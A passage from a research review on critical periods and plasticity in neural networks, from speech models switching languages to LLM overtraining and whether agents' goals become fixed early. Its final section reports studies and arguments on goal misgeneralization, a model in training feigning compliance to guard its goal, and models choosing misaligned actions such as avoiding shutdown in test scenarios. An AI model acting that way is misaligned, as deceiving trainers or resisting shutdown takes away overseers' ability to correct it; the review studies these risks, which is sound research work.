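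*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports a benefit from a fixed memory limit comparable to human working memory, so memory may not need to grow to be helpful. Mita and colleagues studied why early learning might be efficient. They didn't delay the start of learning or add an L2, so they didn't test whether the opportunity to learn ever ends.

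### Speech models that change languages

*Lost but not erased* asks whether experience alone could explain what happens to children adopted into a new language. Some adoptees who no longer understand their birth language still respond to it in measurable ways. Brain scans of adoptees who had switched from Mandarin to French resembled those of Mandarin speakers more than those of people who had only known French. Korean-born adoptees in the Netherlands and Sweden relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast, but in the Swedish study the advantage didn't extend to grammar.

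The researchers simulated adoption with speech-recognition models with 109 million weights. Each model has a 12-layer encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which turns the encoder's output into text. The models learned German, French or English and then switched abruptly to another of the three. The learning rate rose during the first 12,000 updates and never decayed, so a shrinking learning rate can't have protected any traces of the first language.

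In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next token in German fell to 25.9%, about what it would have scored by ignoring the sound (25.4%). It learned French faster than a model starting from random weights. After the same total number of updates, it reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French. Training on German first therefore did no measurable harm to the model's French, even though it had 8,400 fewer updates in French.

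Traces of the L1 remained, mainly in encoder layers 1 to 4. The researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify German speech sounds. The classifiers did better on the adopted model than on the French-only one, with the largest advantage in these early layers and none in the last four.

They also compared how similarly different models represented the same 500 German recordings. On a scale where 0% is the similarity between models of different languages and 100% is the similarity between models of the same language, the adopted model was about 8% closer to German-trained models than a French-only model was. A model that had switched from English to French was about 6% closer. Because German and English are related and the uncertainty ranges overlap, this measure doesn't clearly separate traces of German from a general benefit of learning a Germanic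 language.

### Why relearning shows what accuracy hides

Savings means relearning something apparently forgotten faster than learning it for the first time. The researchers measured it by training the finished models on German. The adopted model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the model that had started with English. Most of the advantage therefore came from earlier experience with German specifically.

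A model can show savings even when its accuracy is no better than guessing, because accuracy depends on every layer. Suppose the network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ extracts features from the sound $x$ and $g$ turns them into words. If training on French rewrites $g$, accuracy on German drops sharply, even if $f$ still extracts all the features needed to tell German sounds apart. Relearning German is then quicker than learning it from scratch, because only $g$ has to change.

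The accuracy test may also have exaggerated the loss. The researchers paired the changing encoder with the decoder saved before the switch. If the encoder still contained the same information in a different form, the old decoder could no longer use it.

To find where the savings came from, they exchanged groups of layers between the adopted and French-only models. They briefly trained a small part of the transplanted layers on French so that these would work with the rest of the network, then taught both models German. Exchanging the first four layers slowed the adopted model relative to the French-only one, as expected if those layers carry the advantage, and narrowed the gap in learning speed more than exchanging later layers did. Damage from the exchange itself is unlikely to explain the difference, because both models underwent the same operation.

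The same kind of test could show whether Pawlak's reset networks kept anything from their training on blurred pictures. If they relearned to classify blurred pictures faster than networks trained only on sharp ones learned to, they would have kept something that a test on sharp pictures can't detect.

### How the two results fit together

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects aren't an inevitable result of learning, while *Lost but not erased* argues that learning can produce such effects without biological maturation. These claims concern different effects. Constantinescu and colleagues looked for difficulty in learning a second language and resistance to losing the first. The speech models in *Lost but not erased* didn't show those effects either, since they learned French normally and lost the ability to recognize German almost at once. But they kept low-level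 structure that made German easier to relearn.

The text models may have kept something similar. After they switched languages, their scores fell less on GLUE than on BLiMP, and GLUE lets a model learn from English again during fine-tuning. The smaller drop could reflect a form of savings. To test this, researchers would need to fine-tune a model that had never seen English on the same tasks and compare the results.

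*Lost but not erased* proposes that low-level features persist because changing them would disrupt all the layers that depend on them. That would also fit the finding that upside-down pictures are harmless, since they leave low-level features usable. A simpler possibility is that the features learned from German were good enough for French, so training did little to replace them. Igl and colleagues explain lasting damage in image classifiers in a similar way, but the features learned from German did not reduce final accuracy.

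The speech experiments also don't show that early exposure is special, because the L1 always came first and the switch always came before the learning rate had first reached its full value. In three of the four language switches used to test the effect of longer L1 training, the trace peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 L1 updates and then slowly declined. A sliding-window experiment could insert the same amount of German at different points in French training and then measure how quickly each model relearned German. If German sped up relearning equally whenever it appeared, the trace would be a lasting effect of experience without a critical period.

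## Does long pre-training make a language model harder to change?

Very long pre-training slightly slows small language models when they learn a new language. It also makes models lose more of their old skills during fine-tuning, which is almost the opposite of being harder to change. Neither effect is strictly a critical period, since both concern the amount of earlier training and not the timing of a particular experience. The best evidence that a language model's earliest data can have a lasting effect is that a short initial phase of training on abstract symbols improved later performance.

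### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style transformers on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. They ran this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

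They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve on held-out Vietnamese text. A smaller area means faster learning. If $A_k$ is the area after cycle $k$, the percentage change since the first cycle is

$$100\left(\frac{A_k}{A_1}-1\right)$$

In most of the models, more training helped at first because knowledge of the other languages carried over to Vietnamese, but then the area began to grow. The researchers smoothed the curve and took its lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss. To locate the onset more precisely, they added tests after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. The sizes below exclude the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

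| Weights | Onset, in blocks of 5 billion tokens | Tokens at onset |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

The best-fitting formula was

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.827}$$

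where $T$ is the onset in blocks and $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the onset by about 1.8. Extrapolation gives an onset of 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models lose plasticity later, but with diminishing returns. The table clearly shows the delay but doesn't establish the diminishing returns. The exponent relating onset to model size was estimated from only eight models, with a standard error of 0.103. By our calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean that onset grows in proportion to size. The formula also gives an onset of 32 blocks for the 53-million-weight model, which actually reached 54. All eight models are tiny by current standards, and a model with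 7 billion weights is 22 times as large as the biggest of them.

The loss of plasticity was also small and gradual. A model learns Vietnamese best at the onset, so it still learns well just after it. The 27-million-weight model reached the onset after 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion to become as slow as it had been after the first cycle. The experiments on second languages may have found no such slowdown because their models had trained on at most about 29 billion tokens of a first language.

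The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so the effect doesn't require abrupt changes of language. It doesn't require a falling learning rate either, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up for each language. But the weights tended to grow, which may have made each step smaller in proportion. Repeating the late Vietnamese tests at a higher learning rate would show how much of the slowdown this explains.

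None of the usual warning signs inside the models coincided with the onset of the decline. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units became nearly inactive. Yet the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse after the fifth cycle without any increase in inactive units.

### Why more pre-training can mean more forgetting

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on a test of instruction-following, and 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy with half as much pre-training.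 The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in models with 7 billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

Because all the copies came from a single run, the later ones had also trained at lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

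If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the rise in the pre-training loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Longer pre-training raises $\kappa$, so the same change does more damage. Suppose that extra pre-training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the damage from fine-tuning from 0.10 to 0.20. The final loss then goes up, from 3.10 to 3.15.

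Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network, which learns strong singular modes before weak ones. Let each layer be a $d\times d$ matrix, and add noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight after training. Learning a mode of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss. But each layer's noise now also passes through the weights that the other layer uses for this mode, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change is

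$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

For example, with $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, learning a mode of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4, while noise adds back 1. Learning a mode of strength 0.2 reduces the loss by only 0.04, while noise adds 0.1, so the noisy network would have a lower loss without that mode. The last details a network learns can therefore add more loss through sensitivity to noise than they remove by improving accuracy.

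Fine-tuning after long pre-training mostly harmed old skills. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-million-weight model on six new tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. Longer pre-training eventually worsened the model's predictions of web text in four cases, but its performance on the new task in only two. This does little to confirm Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' extrapolation, because their experiment measured slower learning and most of the damage here was forgetting. The trouble did begin at a similar point, though, beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights.

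### How the end of training affects fragility

The falling learning rate may matter more than the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) starts from the stability limit on curvature, $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As the learning rate falls, this limit rises, so the model can settle in a sharper part of the loss landscape.

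They tested this on five language models with public checkpoints. Two of these, SmolLM3 and Apertus, were trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay phase. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. This evidence is correlational, but the timing is hard to explain by token count alone.

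Learning rate decay may not be the whole cause. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile. But a longer run also takes more steps at low learning rates, so it is hard to separate the effect of decay from the effect of longer training.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how far the predictions shifted. This shift is roughly proportional to the trace of the Fisher information. The estimate rose late in training, whereas the trace usually falls in image classifiers. The researchers describe the overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones.

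In four models with about a billion weights, a higher learning rate during fine-tuning caused more forgetting, even when the models fitted the new data equally well. Raising the learning rate also repaired most of the damage from blur in image classifiers. In both cases, a high rate seems to overwrite earlier learning, whether that learning is valuable or harmful.

Some of the researchers behind the overtraining study have since looked for ways to make models less fragile. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimizer that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

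$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In a 60-million-weight model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.1 after pre-training with SAM and by 0.5 after ordinary pre-training. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay phase also reduced forgetting, even where they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

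Watts and colleagues then applied the method to a billion-weight model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, about 1% of its total training, with either this optimizer or the usual one. The new optimizer reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 35% after fine-tuning on instructions, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on music data. A model's fragility therefore depends partly on how its training ends, whereas after a critical period, changes to training have little effect.

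### Stronger weight decay during pre-training

Weight decay can also make a model easier to fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay (the usual setting is 0.1). It then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning questions and compared the average results.

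| Model | Pre-training tokens per weight | Best setting for pre-training loss | Best setting after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pre-training loss slightly worse (2.621 instead of 2.609), but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A weight decay of 1.0 gave a loss of 2.706 and still produced better fine-tuned results than the default.

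Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score on the new task, which depends on both what the model already knew and how well it learned. Stronger weight decay also helped a simple classifier predict a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal values. Models with stronger weight decay may therefore have scored higher after fine-tuning because they started with more usable features, rather than because their weights were easier to change.

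The best weight decay setting was lower when models were trained on more tokens per parameter, and Han and colleagues caution that the advantage might not hold for very large or very heavily trained models. They also kept weight decay on throughout pre-training, so their results can't show whether it matters mainly early in training, as it does in image classifiers.

### A short early phase with lasting benefits

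In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's first data have a lasting effect. Before language training, they trained small models to track a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Each example lists a series of operations, and the model must give the final contents of the memory. For instance, adding A, adding B, removing an item and adding C leaves A and C. The language training that followed used 2.7 billion tokens for a model with 135 million weights, and the stack training used about 1% as many.

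The early phase hardly changed how well that model predicted ordinary text. The difference appeared after fine-tuning on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Training before fine-tuning | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
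| Language only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack, then language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Language, then stack at the same rate as above | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| Language, then stack at a tenth of that rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

The gains came mainly on questions where each step depends on the one before. Questions that only compare or combine separate facts showed no consistent improvement. The researchers found the advantage at every point they tested in language training. This is good evidence that it persists, but only up to 20 tokens per weight, far less training than in the overtraining studies. With 360 million weights, the benefit remained on two of the three question sets, though this result comes from a single pre-training run.

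Shinnick and colleagues also varied the timing of the stack phase, inserting it at the start of language training, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. It helped most at the start, less partway through and not at all at the end. The result at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because late stack training at the original learning rate badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions, and no language training followed to repair it. At a tenth of that rate, the stack training may have been too weak to teach the model much. The insertions partway through are a fairer test, but they were still followed by less language training than the insertion at the start, and at a lower learning rate.

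The benefit depended on what the model learned in the early phase. In an experiment on an artificial task that required following a chain of links, the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each matrix. This kept the weights' values but destroyed their arrangement, and most of the benefit disappeared.

They also replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. Models that began with the queue did worse on the question sets than models with no abstract training, although they predicted ordinary text about as well. This is closer to the harm in the blur experiments, because a brief, unsuitable start lowered performance even after much longer normal training. To establish a critical period, researchers would also need to show that the queue phase does less harm when it comes later in training.

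## Could a network's goals have a critical period?

A network's goals could in principle have a critical period, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The closest experiment trained small agents in mazes on one goal and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still tended to choose objects that resembled their first goal, although the order of the goals explained little of their behaviour overall. Several studies of language models have compared earlier and later training data, but they measured what the models wrote or which answer they picked, and none isolated the effect of early data.

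### What would count as a critical period for goals

A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour steers towards, including when that outcome differs from what training rewarded. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a red cross in a maze. It may be steering towards red things or towards crosses, and both would earn the same reward. We can tell which only by separating colour from shape, for example by putting a red ring and a blue cross in the same maze.

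To test for a critical period, we could train two groups of agents that differ only at the start. Red-first agents earn their early rewards for reaching anything red, and cross-first agents for reaching any cross. Both groups then train on red crosses until they are equally good at finding them. If $q_{\text{red}}$ and $q_{\text{cross}}$ are the shares of conflict tests in which each group goes to the red ring, the lasting effect of the early rewards is

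$$\Delta = q_{\text{red}} - q_{\text{cross}}$$

If red-first agents choose the red ring in 80% of the tests and cross-first agents in 30%, $\Delta$ is 0.5.

A critical period for goals requires $\Delta$ to stay above zero after the shared training. It also requires $\Delta$ to be larger when the differing phase comes early than when the same phase comes later, followed by an equal amount of shared training. If $\Delta$ is zero, the early rewards had no lasting effect on what the agents pursue. If $\Delta$ is above zero but the same whenever the phase occurs, past rewards have lasting effects, but early rewards don't have a larger effect than later ones.

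A lasting difference is stronger evidence if the shared training could have removed it. When the agents see only red crosses, both goals earn the same reward, so a difference can last because training doesn't correct it, like a wrong prediction for a hidden entry in matrix completion. If one later maze in 20 instead contained both a red ring and a blue cross, and only the cross earned a reward, agents that steer towards red things would lose rewards, and gradient descent could correct them. If red-first agents still chose the red ring more often after that training, it would be much better evidence that their goal had become hard to change.

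### Telling goals from skills and features

An agent that misses the blue cross may simply be bad at mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two checks for this. Some of its agents learned a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but not everywhere. The researchers first measured performance on levels where the two goals coincide, and it was high in both cheese-finding tasks, whatever the training method. They then scored the agents by the proxy goal, a score never used in training, on levels where the goals conflict. Agents that did badly by the intended goal tended to do well by the proxy goal, so they were still competent but were pursuing the wrong goal.

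Agents with severe primacy bias would fail the first check, so their results tell us nothing about goals.

A lasting change in the network's features is harder to rule out. If early rewards for red objects leave an agent with poor shape detectors, it may choose the red ring because it can't tell a ring from a cross. Blur causes this kind of damage. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to read an object's shape from the network's internal activations. If both groups of agents represent shape equally well but choose differently, they must be using shape information differently.

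### Why an early goal might last

Behaviour that already earns the reward leaves little signal for learning anything else. Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train agents, change the weights on average in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a|s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward, and the gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. If an agent reliably reaches red crosses, $R-b$ is close to zero whichever goal it pursues. Competing pathways in a network block each other's learning in a similar way.

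Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe this more generally in their essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If it is high, the features that a network learns first can "screen off" others that would have done the same job, which affects how the final model behaves in new situations. In one of their diagrams, an early feature A leads to C, an early feature B leads to D, and no model can have both C and D. A small change that made the network learn A before B could then determine whether it ended up with C or D.

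They also describe how stable alternatives of this kind would show up in an experiment. The effect of a weak intervention would fade almost completely, while a strong enough one would push the model into a different state permanently. The results would therefore fall into two clusters.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests where a wrong early goal could come from, which *Path dependence* doesn't explain. Complex environments contain many proxies for a difficult goal, and some are simpler to pursue or bring reward more often. Eating rich food, for example, is a proxy for evolutionary fitness. A network may well learn such a proxy first. However, the paper attributes the choice of proxy mostly to inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. If those biases favour the same proxy whatever the network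 learns first, it can end up with the wrong goal even if its goals have no critical period.

Shard theory suggests that experience builds values piece by piece. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that human values are influences on decisions ("shards") that form through rewarding events and become active in particular contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, become stronger and more general. If artificial agents learned this way, their first rewards would create their first shards, which would affect their actions and the rewards they came across next.

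That is a large step from a theory of human values, and the theory may be incomplete even for humans. *Shard theory*, a review that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local.

Unlike image classifiers, agents also influence their own training data. An agent that heads for red objects rarely finds out what happens when it reaches a blue cross, even if the blue cross would give more reward. Its first goal could last because the agent gathers too little evidence against it, though its weights may be as easy to change as ever.

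A more speculative argument applies only to models that can recognize that they are in training. Such a model might behave as its trainers want so that they don't change its goal. Training would then put little pressure on the goal, because the model would earn its rewards whatever its goal was. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* as goal guarding and goal crystallisation. They suggest that starting post-training with values close to the intended ones could reduce the risk, but they leave testing this to future work.

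*Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* explains that Hubinger considers deceptive models under both high and low path dependence, because training might work either way. His concern doesn't depend on early goals becoming fixed, so evidence against a critical period would not remove it.

### Why it might not

Networks that trained on upside-down pictures or swapped labels recovered quickly, apparently because they could keep most of what they had learned. A goal might be just as easy to change if it is only a link between existing features and actions. An agent that already detects both red and crosses, but pursues only one of them, would just need to connect its movements to the other.

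This inference is weak for two reasons. Nobody has shown that goals depend mainly on a few high-level weights. Also, after a label swap, nearly every picture produces a large error until the network adjusts, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may make no mistakes in any of its later training.

The lasting damage from blur is also a poor guide, because blur made networks less accurate, while a critical period for goals requires two equally competent systems. The linear network with two pathways is a closer parallel because its early deficit changed only its internal organization, but that change alone need not affect behaviour.

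Fine-tuning raises another doubt, because it often changes a language model's behaviour with little data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. A small number of these opposite examples was enough to make positive or safe outputs drop rapidly. If a few hundred examples can reverse what a model does, its early training can't have fixed that behaviour very firmly. But outputs may be easier to change than goals. A fine-tuned model may behave differently only in situations like those in the new data.

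Hebbar and Hubinger give further reasons why path dependence might be low. A network might reorganize itself abruptly late in training and wipe out its early structures, or the data might favour one solution so strongly that every training run reaches it. They remain mostly agnostic. One reader of the essay cited induction heads as evidence for low path dependence. These components, which help language models continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

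Agreement between ordinary training runs can't show whether a network's goals have a critical period, though. Even if a thousand random starts all led to the same goal, a brief change to the early rewards might still lead to a different one.

### One goal after another in a maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to testing the hypothesis. Brown and Young trained convolutional networks to move through 8 by 8 mazes towards an object of a particular colour and shape. A network gained one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. Training on each goal lasted three million steps.

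They trained 12 agents, each on a different first goal, and then trained copies of each agent on eight second goals. This gave 96 agents with two goals. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

The agents' choices were consistent enough to treat as preferences. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a more lopsided choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

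Agents with the same second goal, later training and total number of steps still made different choices depending on their first goal. After the second stage, they continued to favour the first goal's colour and shape, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, while the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. In such cases, swapping the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

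Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of its two. Training on an object raises the values of its features at a rate proportional to

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{V}\right)p(1-p), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent reaches the object, and $V$ is the value at which learning stops. Learning slows as the agent succeeds more often because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which also lowers Fisher information as a classifier becomes confident.

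In a simple case, all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and $V$ is 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue cross, then red ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
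| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, an agent trained first on red crosses and then on red rings should still choose a red cross about 2.7 times as often as a red ring. More training on red rings alone wouldn't change this, because their value has already reached 4, but training in mazes that contain both objects and reward only the ring would.

This is evidence that early goals can persist, but the evidence that timing matters is weaker. The agents' choices depended more on what they had trained on than on when they had trained on it. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted those choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that ignored everything except the last stage did worse.

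That comparison may understate the effect of order. In our simple case, order matters only if the two goals share exactly one feature, which by our count is true of 40 of the 96 agents. The comparison also covered a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained on only one goal.

Swapping the two stages keeps the total exposure to each goal the same but also changes which goal came last, so the experiment can't separate an effect of early training from an effect of recent training. Adding a third stage that was the same for every agent would help separate them. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed and used only one kind of network.

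The experiment measures goals more directly than a questionnaire would, since an agent had to travel to the object it chose. But a weak preference for rings could partly mean that the agents were bad at detecting them. An agent that can already find its target by colour gets little training signal for learning the shape.

### When language models receive the data

Experiments on language models are larger, but it is harder to tell what the models are pursuing, if anything. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. In some runs, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They gave each trained model thousands of scenarios with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned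 action, such as avoiding a shutdown, would be useful for many goals.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on scenarios related to the synthetic documents. Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%, so the earlier data still affected the models' choices.

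But the later training did little to correct those choices. Its safety examples mainly covered misuse, such as harmful requests, while the tests covered deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after it, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model.

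Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents about well-behaved AI appeared. One model received them throughout, and another received them only in an extra stage at the end, with about one eleventh as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the first model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. If models were especially sensitive early on, we would expect the first model to have had a much bigger advantage.

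However, the first model also received the documents late in training, so its result doesn't show what the early ones contributed. A model that received the documents only in the first half of training would be a better test. Two of the schedules used the same 500 million synthetic tokens, one in the last 9% of training and the other in the last 1%, but both are late. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds.

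In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models with 1.7 billion weights started training on safety data. This data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the risks, examples of refusals, and in some runs a tag that marked harmful text. The models received it from the start, after 20% or 60% of their 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Until then they trained only on safe text. The models were about equally competent, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven ability tests.

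With ordinary text generation, the models that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to produce harmful text. With a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful tag, introducing safety data at the beginning of training worked best. An earlier start also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal values.

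The models differed in their total exposure to safety data, because the data continued to the end of training once introduced. They were present for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but they take the fact that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer as a sign that timing matters too. Timing may matter, but a moderate amount of safety data could also be best regardless of when it is introduced. The study also measured harmful outputs rather than goals, and a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without pursuing any particular outcome.

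### Stated values and elastic models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after pre-training. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on example conversations, and then trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They used another language model to classify each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral.

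The first stage changed the models' answers quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the stage. When trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the same model became more supportive of immigration instead. The second stage usually changed answers less, although one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

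Bhatia and colleagues found a simpler explanation for this than a plastic period followed by a stable one. In standard preference data, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take similar positions, so the second stage gives the model little signal to change its own. They then created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, a method called DPO raised the model's support on immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

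Another method, PPO, still changed almost nothing. But PPO penalizes the model for departing from the outputs it gave at the start of the stage, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty makes the training method itself preserve earlier behavior, much as the penalty on weights did in the bilingual models that kept their first language.

Bhatia and colleagues didn't swap the two stages or give the same data at different times, so their results can't isolate the effect of timing. They also measured stated positions, and a model can write in support of a policy without doing anything to bring it about.

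Ji and colleagues propose that models tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. In their experiments, models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster when they were then trained on unsafe examples. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

Their explanation depends on the amount of data. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset $D_i$ changes in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

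$$|D_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i} \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i}$ is the change in the divergence between the model's outputs and the data. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes 1,000 times as much. The formula has no term for order, so a large dataset should have the same advantage if it comes second. Dataset size could therefore give pre-training lasting effects without a critical period.

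Ji and colleagues also saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. In one comparison, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the loss was 0.159, against 0.202 for the reverse. They conclude that a model is easier to move back than forward. But the earlier copy's answers may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss. These experiments varied the amount of training without holding total exposure fixed, and they measured the tone and safety of outputs rather than goals.

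### The missing experiment

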